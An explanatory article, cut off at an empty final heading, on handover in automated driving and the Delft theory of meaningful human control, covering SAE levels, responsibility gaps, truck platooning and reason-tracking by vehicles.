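# Meaningful human control of automated driving and the problem of handover to drivers

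## Levels of driving automation and the moment of handover

Driving automation is hardware and software that continuously does part or all of the driving, unlike emergency braking, which acts only for a moment. Engineers sort it into six levels, from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the system can drive wherever a reasonably skilled person could. At the levels in between, the car may steer, brake and accelerate by itself while its makers still rely on someone in the driver's seat, either to watch it constantly or to take over when it reaches its limits. Handover is the moment when the driving passes from the car to that person. Psychologists and engineers study it because people may do it badly. Lawyers and philosophers are concerned that a person who does it badly may be held responsible for the crash.

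A car may be travelling on a motorway at 110 km/h with its automation switched on when it reaches a stretch where a road crew closed the right-hand lane overnight. Cones run diagonally across the lane, temporary yellow lines cross the old white ones, and the car's software cannot handle the changed layout.

If the car has partial automation (Level 2), the driver should already have seen the cones. The system keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front, but it recognises only some of what happens on the road, and it may follow the old white line towards the cones without any warning. The driver has to notice this and steer or brake at once. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but all of them require drivers to keep watching the road.

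With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may be reading email on a phone when traffic cones appear ahead. The system has to detect that it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for and signal the driver to take over, which is called a takeover request. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds while the driver puts the phone down, looks up, works out what the cones mean and takes the wheel. If the driver does nothing, the car may brake to a stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lamps, though Level 3 does not require this.

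High automation (Level 4) requires nothing of the person. If the system cannot get past the roadworks, it stops the car safely by itself, on the shoulder where there is one. It may first offer control to the person in the driver's seat, who does not have to respond and may be asleep. A driverless taxi can also alert a remote employee that it is stuck. The employee draws a new path around the site, and the car drives that path itself.

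### The vocabulary of the standard

These roles come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an association of engineers. Engineers usually call it J3016, and the April 2021 edition is still current. ISO, the international standards body, publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which it has marked for revision.

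The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International divides it into six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, and leaves the driver to complete the monitoring and responding. At roadworks the driver's part is harder, because steering is easy once someone has understood how the cones direct traffic.

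The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, including road type, weather, time of day, traffic and road markings. The standard gives the example of a system for slow motorway traffic in fair weather on well-marked roads with no construction, so our roadworks would fall outside its domain. The limit is not always so clear. In another example, a Level 3 system needs visible lane lines. If the lines fade briefly, it uses a digital map or follows the car ahead, but if they stay hidden for longer, it issues a takeover request. A person who has looked away depends entirely on the system to detect when it has reached the limit of its domain.

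*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or leaves its domain. The person or the system must then either resume driving or bring the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. SAE International treats fallback as a separate function from driving because a system may be able to do one but not the other. A Level 3 car does all the driving within its domain, and some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves when the shoulder is clear. They remain Level 3 if, in some situations, only the person can perform the fallback.

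| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring and responding | Fallback | Domain | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Person and system | Person | Person | Limited | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Person | Person | Limited | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
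| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

The person has a different kind of role at Level 3 than at Level 2. A Level 2 driver supervises, which SAE International uses to mean monitoring the system, correcting it when it acts wrongly and doing the rest of the driving. A Level 3 user need only be receptive, which SAE's standard compares to noticing a telephone ring without watching the phone.

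### What a level leaves out

A level of automation describes how the maker has divided the work between person and system, not how well either does it. The maker assigns the level based on its design intentions, and according to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively verify the assignment. Neglecting a role also does not change it, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the fallback-ready user, just as a driver who ignores the road is still the driver.

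The numbers also do not rank cars by safety or sophistication. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, and a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather needs far more capable technology. SAE International rules out fractions and half-steps, but marketing departments use them anyway. Mercedes-Benz calls its newest driver assistance "Level 2++" (Bierenkoven, *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech*), and Chinese carmakers have promoted "L2.9 smart driving" (City News Service, *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*). Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels. They found that people consider the levels when choosing a car, even though the taxonomy is less clear to its audience than it should be. They want it revised but concede that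 a clearly better one is hard to write.

SAE International strongly discourages using the word "control" to describe who does what in an automated car. Engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by it, and saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that no human has any authority left. The rule is sensible for a technical vocabulary, but it means that nobody can tell from a car's level whether its driver has the kind of control that would make blame fair. A Dutch research group took up that question under the name of meaningful human control.

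### What is on the road at the end of 2026

Automation in cars sold to private buyers is now mostly Level 2. BMW sells a motorway assistant that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they keep watching the road. Its Level 3 system let drivers look away, but only in slow traffic on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. That system was on sale from 2024 to the middle of 2026, according to a BMW overview cited in Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. Mercedes-Benz has also left Level 3 out of its newest S-Class. Level 4 cars operate as taxis. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes San Francisco streets full of driverless cars from Waymo and Zoox, which passengers summon by phone. Remote assistants help driverless cars out of trouble, and in August AVSC (2026), an industry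 consortium for automated vehicle safety, published guidance on training them. In China, mandatory national standards will apply to Level 2 systems from January 2027 and to Levels 3 and 4 from that July.

### Planned exits, urgent requests and silent failures

Handovers differ most in how much notice the person gets. In a planned exit, the system can detect well in advance that its domain will end, because the motorway ends or its map shows roadworks, so it can alert the person early and hand over the driving in calm conditions. The person must respond to the alert at Level 3, but at Level 4 responding is optional, and the car will stop itself if the passenger ignores the alert.

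An urgent takeover request comes when something unforeseen happens or a component fails. SAE International's examples include a crash scene on a motorway and a fault in a radar sensor, after which the car slows down and keeps driving for several seconds so that the person can take over in an orderly way. The time budget is the interval between the request and the moment the car can no longer cope. At 110 km/h a car covers about 30 metres per second, so a budget of five seconds is roughly 150 metres of road. The standard contains no figure beyond "at least several seconds". It requires that the request come in time for an appropriate response, but experiments have to find out how much time drivers need for that. Driver-support systems can be even more abrupt. In one of SAE International's examples, a lane-keeping system with a failed camera shows its message and switches itself off at the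 same moment.

In a silent failure, the automation makes a mistake and keeps driving without warning the driver. Engadget's tester experienced one in a Mercedes-Benz on a Californian highway, when the car failed to detect another approaching fast in the left lane and began to move into its path. He was watching and grabbed the wheel. In October 2025, a Changan saloon with its driving assistance engaged failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane on an expressway in Jiangxi Province and ran into it, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. City News Service reports that the official investigation named the driver's over-reliance on the system and his distraction as the primary causes.

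At Level 2, the driver supervises the automation in order to catch its silent failures. At Level 3, SAE International expects the user to respond to an evident fault in the vehicle, such as a burst tyre, even without a takeover request. It does not expect the user to check the automation's driving, because the system monitors its own performance. This division of roles leaves nobody to catch an error that the system itself misses. If a Level 3 car misreads traffic cones and doesn't detect its mistake, for example, it issues no takeover request, and the user who might have seen the danger is allowed to be looking at something else.

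### Ability and blame

A handover therefore raises two questions. The first is whether an ordinary driver can do what the role demands, which may mean staying alert for an hour behind a system that hardly ever errs or working out what the traffic is doing within a few seconds of looking up. Experiments can answer this, at least for the people and situations they test. The second is whether it is fair to blame a driver who fails. Inability usually excuses a driver, but one who fell asleep at Level 3 is still at fault for sleeping, even though he was unable to respond. Conversely, a driver who could have braked in time may deserve little blame if the maker's advertising had persuaded him that the car would brake.

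In the Jiangxi case, the system was driver assistance, so the driver was responsible for watching for the trailer, and he was not doing so. An inquiry cannot determine from the level of automation alone whether people in general can keep up that watch, or whether the manufacturer should have counted on them to.

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no one can fairly be blamed for a harm. The idea is credited to Andreas Matthias, who described it in 2004 with machine learning in mind. As Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) summarise his argument in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, we can fairly blame people for a harm only if they could to some extent predict and control what led to it. Systems that learn from data can behave in ways that neither their users nor their designers foresaw, so there may be harms for which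 no one meets these conditions.

Some philosophers doubt that such gaps exist or that they are new. Santoni de Sio and colleagues disagree, and they extend the idea beyond blame by adopting a classification of four kinds of gap. One is a gap in culpability. The others are gaps in people's ability to explain to others what a system they are part of has done, in officials' ability to account for it in public, and in active responsibility, meaning the capacity to meet one's obligations towards the system in the first place. Active responsibility is the most relevant to handover because it can be missing before anything has gone wrong. A driver who must take over within seconds but has never practised doing so already has a duty that he may be unable to carry out.

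In one version of the roadworks example, the Level 3 car issues its takeover request four seconds before the cones. The driver looks up, grabs the wheel, swerves and hits a member of the road crew. He took over as the car signalled, but did it badly. The engineers can reply that the request went out as designed and that none of them could have foreseen this arrangement of lines and cones. If four seconds was too short for most people, the driver has a strong excuse, and attention moves to whoever chose that interval.

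## The Dutch research program and its idea of control

Military lawyers and campaigners encountered the responsibility gap before it became a concern in automated driving. A weapon that selects its own targets may kill civilians by mistake, and the officer who launched it may have had no part in that choice. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, proposed that international law require meaningful human control over every individual attack. Article 36 had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots a year earlier, but several governments showed more interest in the demand for control.

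The phrase spread before people agreed on what it meant. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people were leaving out the words about individual attacks, so the control could apply to a whole weapon system, to its critical functions or to each attack. The omission matters even more for cars, because driving has no unit as distinct as an attack. A car adjusts its steering and speed continuously, so nobody could approve each adjustment.

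Dutch experts were already applying the idea to cars in 2016. According to Connekt's *‘Meaningful human control’ should ground moral choices re automated driving* (2016), a series of seminars that year on the ethics of self-driving vehicles ended with the advice that people should always keep control over the system's behaviour. The advice did not include a theory of what such control consists of.

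### Guidance control and the two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that engineers and policymakers could not derive designs or laws from the phrase "meaningful human control" until someone had worked out its meaning. They wanted to rule out some weak forms of control. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on has little control, and a person whose actions do affect the outcome may still misjudge what the machine can do. Laws can hold such people liable anyway, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought this unfair and, in criminal cases, hard to enforce.

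They built their answer on compatibilism, the view in the philosophy of free will that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have causes. On this view, delegating a decision to a machine does not automatically end human responsibility for it. The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two conditions. First, the process by which a person decides must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of circumstances a strong reason to act differently would change what the person does. An agoraphobic who cannot bring himself to cross the street to help someone fails this condition, even if he knows that he ought to help. Second, the process must be the person's own, which means he must see that his choices affect the world and that others may fairly hold him to account for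 them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition, because he knew what he was relying on and cannot blame the coin.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about individual minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt both requirements to a larger system in which the machine, its operators and its designers are all part of the process by which people act. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires at least one person in the design or use of the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

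Neither condition guarantees that the system does good. A commander may knowingly use a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians to carry out an unlawful attack. On this account, the weapon is still under meaningful human control, since it serves the commander's reasons and he is clearly to blame. A gap arises in a case where nobody has bad intentions. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because it requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

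Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that someone can be in control from a distance, provided that the person really understands the system and official procedures do not merely assume that understanding. They therefore reject the view of some critics of autonomous weapons that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Applied to cars, the theory implies that a designer or a legislator could be in control of a vehicle without ever sitting in it. It does not settle how much blame each of them deserves. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that both conditions come in degrees, and that the theory does not determine how much control a person needs before blame is fair.

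### The project of 2017 to 2021

The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO) partly funded a project to develop the theory for driving, under grant MVI.16.044. Philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers at Delft ran it from 2017 to 2021. TU Delft announced three test cases: cars that a person or the automation can drive, small driverless pods, and platoons of trucks. According to TU Delft's summary, the team hypothesized that more automation need not mean less human control.

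Some of the program's partners could have applied its results. SWOV's *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, a notice from the Dutch road safety institute, lists RDW, which approves vehicles for Dutch roads, and CBR, which examines drivers, as well as Toyota, DAF Trucks and the transport operator Transdev. AMS Institute's *Who is in control of self-driving cars?* adds two insurers and the motorists' association ANWB but lists no vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers may not have withdrawn, since Santoni de Sio and colleagues still thanked car manufacturers in 2022.

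The philosophers worked mainly on tracking, a condition that leaves open whose reasons a car should follow. They drew up a "proximity scale" that orders reasons by how close they are to what the car does, from a driver's intention to brake to a society's general aims. For tracing, the team devised an "evaluation cascade", a table for scoring how far each person meets the condition. The engineers sorted the components of driving into vehicle, driver, infrastructure and environment, and wrote equations for some of the connections between them. In their example, a highly automated car on a city street gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while pursuing both safety and a timely arrival. They left out many connections, including the effect of a society's values on the risks it accepts, because they had no feasible way to express them mathematically. The example shows that a designer can turn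 some human reasons into quantities for a control system, but it does not test whether drivers of such a car would be safer or more fairly blamed.

The psychologists started from a narrower idea of control. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, took three requirements from the weapons debate: operators should make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about whether an action is lawful in its context, and be properly trained. All three concern the operator, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a designer to satisfy tracing. The difference never became an open dispute, but it explains why the psychologists studied drivers almost exclusively.

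### Who controls the following trucks?

In a truck platoon, several trucks drive close together to save fuel, and a data link lets the ones behind match the leader's speed almost immediately. In *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018) used platooning to compare meaningful human control with what they call operational control. A person has operational control if he is in direct causal contact with the vehicle, as when he turns the wheel and the truck turns.

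A driver who joins the platoon hands over steering and speed, and the truck closes to 0.3 seconds behind the one in front, which is less than seven metres at 80 km/h. The driver is supposed to monitor the system, but the trailer ahead blocks nearly all of his view, and 0.3 seconds is too short for him to react to a sudden danger. The automation moves his truck, and the driver at the front effectively decides where it goes, though the following driver can still leave the platoon.

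The paper then describes a hypothetical case in which John leads a truck platoon from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. He dislikes the signposted exit and decides to take the next one without telling anyone. A few of the drivers behind him notice, take the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The others follow John into a provincial town, where the trucks get stuck. Their boss, Mr Bos, fires everyone who arrived late, reasoning that they all had a working steering wheel and could have turned it.

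On a plain account of operational control, Mr Bos is right that a following driver is as much to blame as John. Calvert and colleagues think this account misses whose reasons the trucks were responding to. John's truck followed his immediate intention to drive on and his longer-term plan to avoid the exit, and so did the platoon behind him. He also understood that his truck set the route and that others would hold him responsible for it, so he satisfies tracing as well. The trucks behind would respond if their drivers turned the wheel, but the drivers' plan to reach Rotterdam on time had no influence on the trucks. Calvert and colleagues conclude that John alone had meaningful control and that the drivers who missed the exit may not be fully responsible. In their view, even the drivers who got off in time lacked meaningful control and were in a way lucky, because if they had been slower to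 notice, their trucks would have carried them past the exit against their own plans.

The last step is open to doubt. An ordinary truck does not respond to its driver's plans either. It will pass his exit if he forgets to steer, yet we would not say that he has lost control of it. A truck in the platoon differs because it keeps driving competently towards someone else's destination while its own driver can see little and has little to do. Mr Bos could also object that watching the route was one of the few tasks the drivers had left. The paper deals with this by setting aside every ground for blame except control, and because the case is fictional, what John knew can be stipulated.

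Their advice to designers is more persuasive than their verdict on the drivers. Each truck should be given its own driver's destination, follow the lead truck only while the two routes match, and take its exit automatically when they diverge. More automation would then give the following driver more control over where he ends up, as the project's hypothesis predicted. For emergencies, they would relieve following drivers of responsibility for their trucks' movements while in the platoon, because those drivers physically could not do what was required. The lead driver would need information about the state of the other trucks and their drivers.

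### What the psychologists measured

The psychology strand compared what drivers can do with what automated cars require of them. One analysis listed the tasks that each level of automation requires, removes and introduces, and located the critical mismatch around Level 3. A focus group of eleven Dutch driving examiners raised doubts about whether training could close such gaps. A review of 340 papers on the displays and signals that automated cars use to inform drivers found that most studied visual feedback.

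The researchers also wanted to know whether cars or training should adapt to personality, which they measured with the "Big Five", a standard set of traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A preliminary study of 103 people suggested that extraverts report more experience with automated driving than others. Its results also fitted the stereotype of the rich older man who loves technology. Another 120 people answered an online questionnaire about how far they trusted such systems. Trust was about the same across personalities, apart from a moderate correlation among women who scored high on conscientiousness and were nominally neurotic.

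Neither study provides much evidence about handover. Both relied on self-reports, and someone who claims to trust a car may still watch it closely on the road. The one correlation comes from a subgroup of a small sample, and researchers who compare several traits in both sexes can expect to find an occasional pattern by chance.

The team planned a large simulator study that would recruit people across the five traits and measure their workload and driving quality after a takeover request. The pandemic prevented this, and two master's students at Delft each ran a simulator study with one participant instead. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the lead researchers were their own subjects. The students found that a measure of heart-rate variation detects changes in workload during a takeover request, that lane keeping improves with practice over 81 runs, and that an experiment can distinguish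 between more and less urgent requests. These results are useful for choosing instruments, but they can't be used to study the effects of personality, because that requires comparing at least two people and because researchers who designed the test know what is coming, unlike ordinary drivers. In 2022 the team still described the large study as future work.

### Limits and claims of influence

Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that they applied their framework mostly in desk research and simulations, with little feedback from real roads. They considered only safety and responsibility, not values such as privacy and fairness. They did not work out which institutions would put the framework into practice. So the project shows at most that engineers can use the two conditions to analyse a design. It does not show that a car built to satisfy them crashes less often, or that courts would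 divide blame more fairly.

They nevertheless claim that the framework helped others translate the findings into their own fields, citing a European Commission expert group on the ethics of driverless mobility, the harmonisation of vehicle regulations at UNECE (the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe), and Dutch legislation on experiments with self-driving vehicles. The claim about the expert group has some support, because Santoni de Sio is one of the fourteen authors of its 2020 report, but his authorship alone does not show how much of the report came from Delft. For UNECE and the Dutch legislation, the authors do not name any rule that changed. TU Delft's *Dissemination*, a list of the project's papers and talks up to 2020, includes a presentation for RDW, a lecture for CBR and a talk at a lunch in the European Parliament, but nothing at UNECE. These talks reached relevant people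 and may have influenced them, but the list is no evidence that they did.

### Four design properties and later work

Delft researchers had meanwhile begun to apply the theory beyond vehicles, first in the AiTech program and later in the Delft Centre for Meaningful Human Control. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) asked what an engineer should build to satisfy tracking and tracing. They proposed four properties and illustrated them with an automated car and software that screens job applicants.

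Designers should give a system an explicit *moral operational design domain*, which covers how the system ought to be used as well as what it can do. A hammer can be used to injure someone, for example, but it should not be. People and machines should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other. If the driver believes the car is in charge while the car treats the driver as being in charge, neither is in charge. The property most relevant to handover is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. The driver who had four seconds' warning at the roadworks had the authority to steer but perhaps not the ability, so by this standard the maker should either give him more time or reduce his responsibility.

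The remaining property is that people should be able to link the machine's actions to human decisions in both directions. Whoever makes a morally significant decision about the system should be aware at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should later be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it. The authors admit that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition. The property would require companies to log and report design choices, such as the length of a warning.

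The car in their scenario shows how easily roles become confused. They call it conditionally automated, but its driver must supervise constantly, which makes it Level 2 in SAE International's terms. The car does not check whether he is paying attention, and its maker advertises its autonomous features. Researchers from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design arrived at the four properties by brainstorming, starting from the two conditions and working towards solutions. The properties are reasoned proposals, and the paper does not test them on any working system. The researchers also accept that moral boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about morality.

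In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) looked for lessons in aviation and shipping. They attribute the safety of airliners partly to gradual automation developed with pilots. By contrast, they put the accident rate of uncrewed aircraft at roughly a hundred times that of piloted general aircraft, which they blame mainly on poorly designed controls. Operators of systems that hold ships in position described their job as "99% boredom and 1% panic". The comparison with driving is limited because airline pilots are professionals with long training and most drivers are not. SINTEF's white paper *Automated Vehicles* adapts the chapter for car manufacturers, road authorities and regulators.

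Critics have complained throughout that the concept gives too little guidance. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to resolve an ambiguity in the concept before using it further. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) concedes that engineers still lack explicit instructions and that interpretations have diverged, and he proposes general principles for any autonomous system. He considers driving one of the fields where the theory's application is most advanced. However, the methods he reviews for applying it to driving all have Delft authors, himself among them, so his survey gives little evidence that anyone outside the group has adopted them. Experiments with drivers remain rare, though a 2026 simulator study examined shared control, in which the driver and the automation steer together.

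## Tracking and the reasons a car should follow

A car satisfies tracking if its behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If a child runs towards the road, people have a reason for the car to slow down, and it should. If the driver decides to visit her sister instead of going home, the car should take a different exit. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, worked out this condition for dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or the automation can drive. They apply it to a system that includes drivers, road signs and traffic laws as well as the vehicle. A sign can carry a reason because a road designer put it there for a purpose.

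### Michon's three levels of control

In 1985 the traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels. At the strategic level the driver plans the trip, at the tactical level she carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking, and at the operational level she steers and brakes. Each level constrains the one below, so a decision to leave the motorway leads to a change of lane, which leads to a turn of the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio derive from this the idea that a vehicle is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations.

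By that standard, someone who types in an address and falls asleep controls the car, because it goes where she told it to go. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is too weak. The sleeping passenger may not understand how the software turns her plan into movements, so the car may do things on the way that she would have objected to. A program can also meet the standard, since it has operational control of a car if its commands move the wheels, yet nobody can hold a program responsible for a crash. Michon was describing drivers' tasks, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio grant that it is unclear how far he meant his levels as a general theory of control. They object to using the levels to decide whether a person was in charge of an automated car.

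### The proximity scale

Michon's levels cover the tasks of a single driver, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned to the philosophy of action to include other people's reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that intentions can lie at different distances from an act. Someone may open a door intentionally, enter a flat in order to steal, or merely intend to go to the cinema tonight. Michael Bratman's work separates intentions about what to do now (proximal) from those that belong to longer plans (distal). Joseph Raz argued that norms are reasons too, since they coordinate people's more immediate intentions much as plans do.

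The proximity scale orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example, a car steers right. The closest reason is the driver's intention to steer right, followed by her intention to leave the motorway, her plan to go home, her plan to go to bed early, and her goal of doing well in her profession. All of these explain the same movement. Reasons that she shares with other people, such as traffic laws and the values behind them, are further out.

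| Distance from the car's behaviour | Example | Typical holder | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | Steer right now | Driver | Operational |
| Close | Change lanes to reach the exit | Driver | Tactical |
| Further | Go home | Driver or passenger | Strategic |
| Remote | Obey the speed limit | Government | None |
| Most remote | Keep road users safe | Society | None |

Time and complexity determine a reason's place on the scale. A distal reason usually concerns a longer period and breaks down into simpler ones, as a trip home breaks down into roads, turns and braking. The intention to steer right usually doesn't break down further. Only the order of reasons on the scale matters, and a delay does not change it. A vehicle on Mars may respond to an operator on Earth about 14 minutes late, but her intention to steer away from a crater is still the reason closest to the vehicle's behaviour.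 People can also hold a distal reason without any proximal ones. For example, a train passenger plans to reach a city but has no intentions about when the train should brake.

### A driver with two reasons

In 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. The company argued in its defence that he had not been monitoring the car, despite several warnings. If we consider only his proximal reasons, the car was under his control, because it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say this would be enough for an old car without automation.

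The driver of this car had two conflicting reasons. He intended to leave the driving to the automation and to arrive safely. The car responded to the first and was not built to detect the conflict. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it had earlier failed to detect that he was in no state to intervene. It could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its requests. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the result a control gap, in which the driver had stopped acting on his aim of arriving safely and the car could not reliably ensure this for him.

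They conclude that better automation can increase meaningful human control, as with the trucks that would leave the platoon at their own exits. However, the two failures are not equally hard to prevent. A Level 2 system cannot recognise every obstacle, which is why it has a supervising driver. Detecting that the driver has stopped responding is much easier, so the designers are easier to blame if the system can't do it.

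### When reasons conflict

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate how a highly automated car could use two rules to settle conflicts between reasons, though they admit the technology is still imaginary. The car would respond to a proximal reason only if that reason did not conflict with a more distal one. Among the remaining reasons, it would respond to the most proximal.

Suppose a driver wants to run a stop sign and presses the accelerator. His intention is as proximal as a reason can be, but it conflicts with traffic law, so the car stops. If he is taking someone to hospital, the car still stops unless the law makes an exception and the car's designers have included it. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, note that societies may differ over how much freedom to give drivers rushing to an emergency room, and may give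 less to those rushing to work.

Suppose a driver wants to go faster and closes in on the car ahead, while the road authority wants vehicles to keep their distance. Under the two rules, the authority's reason takes priority, so the car drops back. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that this ordering puts safety above individual freedom and that a different algorithm could give drivers more say. The scale shows that the driver and the authority disagree and how their reasons relate to the car's behaviour, but not how many metres the gap should be.

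A driver may also override a correct manoeuvre. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tell two stories about this. Lucy distrusts automation and drives home by hand in thick fog. Her car swerves around a wreck she has not seen. This goes against her intention to drive straight on but fits her plan to get home safely. John (not the platoon leader) reaches the same wreck with his automation on. He knows he ought to help but does not feel like it, so when the car begins to pull over, he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The wheel goes loose, the pedals stop working, and the car parks itself and tells him to get out and help.

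Lucy's car overrides her to serve her own plan, whereas John's car overrides both him and his plan to help the victims and meet the legal duty to rescue them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not campaigning for such cars. Their stories also assume that the car is right, which a real car has no way to verify. A Level 2 driver who grabs the wheel may be correcting a silent failure, and the software may be unable to distinguish this from John's attempt to escape. If a car disconnected the wheel whenever its software classified the driver as wrong, the driver could not correct errors the software had missed. The rules are therefore safe only where the software recognises conflicts more reliably than the driver does, and a reason's distance from the car's behaviour does not show whether that is the case.

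### Whose reasons count in mixed traffic

On city streets, automated cars also encounter people outside cars. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids discussed three ways to help automated cars and human drivers coordinate. Programmers could make the cars imitate human drivers, governments could make people drive more like machines (with speed limiters, for example), or manufacturers could keep a driver for difficult situations. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, extend these options to pedestrians and cyclists and find a problem with each. Cars that imitate people would also copy their speeding, and companies would in effect be legalising it without any democratic authority. Disciplining people more strictly would limit the freedom of pedestrians, who never chose to have automated cars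 around them. Keeping a driver brings back the problem of handover, and manufacturers could shift the blame onto the driver.

They propose instead to ask whose reasons the traffic system should respond to at each moment. For a zebra crossing, they arrange people in a hierarchy, with pedestrians and cyclists at the bottom, then drivers and passengers, then vehicle designers, and at the top the road authority, which also stands for laws and social values. The system responds to the lowest group whose reasons are compatible with those of the groups above it, ignoring any higher group whose own reasons conflict with those above. So a pedestrian who crosses lawfully has priority, and if a driver refuses to stop, the car overrides him and stops. If a pedestrian loiters on the crossing to hold up traffic, the driver may honk or steer carefully around him, but the car will not hit him, because the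 safety requirement at the top of the hierarchy still applies.

Mecacci and colleagues say that the reasons of the bottom two groups, pedestrians and drivers, are about equally close to the system's behaviour, so the proximity scale does not determine their order. They say they put pedestrians first to protect the people most at risk, which is a sensible moral choice. The theory does establish that obeying the wheel and pedals is not enough and that people outside the car can have reasons it should follow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave it to policymakers and the public to decide which reasons a given car should track, and they expect reasonable people to disagree.

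### A car that learns to overtake a cyclist

Calvert and Mecacci put a small part of the theory into equations. In their simulation, a Level 4 car on a two-way city street comes up behind a cyclist and has to choose when to overtake. The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second and weaves from side to side, partly at random. The car's preferred speed is 12 metres per second. The model scores the car as follows:

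- Meaningful human control = tracking + tracing
- Tracking = safety + travel time
- Tracing = knowledge × capacity

The safety score rises with the car's distance from the cyclist and the centre line, and falls with its speed. The travel-time score represents the driver's wish to arrive quickly and falls the longer the car takes to pass. Knowledge starts at 0.4 and approaches 1 as the car meets more cyclists. Capacity is 1 if every attempt has gone well and 0.5 if half have gone badly.

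The car overtakes when 2 × knowledge × capacity × safety exceeds the travel-time score. That score drops while the car waits behind the cyclist, so a lower safety score is enough. Experience also lowers the safety score needed. With a clean record, the car needs a safety score 1.25 times its travel-time score on its first encounter, but only about half its travel-time score after very many encounters. Each bad experience adds a centimetre to the distance it aims to leave. Once the car begins to overtake, it finishes without checking again, so the cyclist may weave into its path. This is a bad experience in the model, and Calvert and Mecacci say it would mean a collision unless the car took some compensating action.

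They ran 200 encounters of up to a minute each. Bad experiences became rarer, the car overtook sooner, and its score for meaningful human control went up. They describe the case as a demonstration, call many of their choices arbitrary, and advise against giving much weight to the absolute values.

Even as a demonstration, it has weaknesses. The knowledge score rises with every encounter whatever happens, so part of the improvement is built into the formula. Adding the tracking and tracing scores lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other, although the theory requires both. Calvert and Mecacci concede that they have no evidence for adding the scores rather than multiplying them. They also assume that drivers or designers understand their role. The equations leave out laws and social values, so they don't represent the conflicts between a driver and the law that the two rules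 were meant to resolve.

### Reasons in everyday traffic

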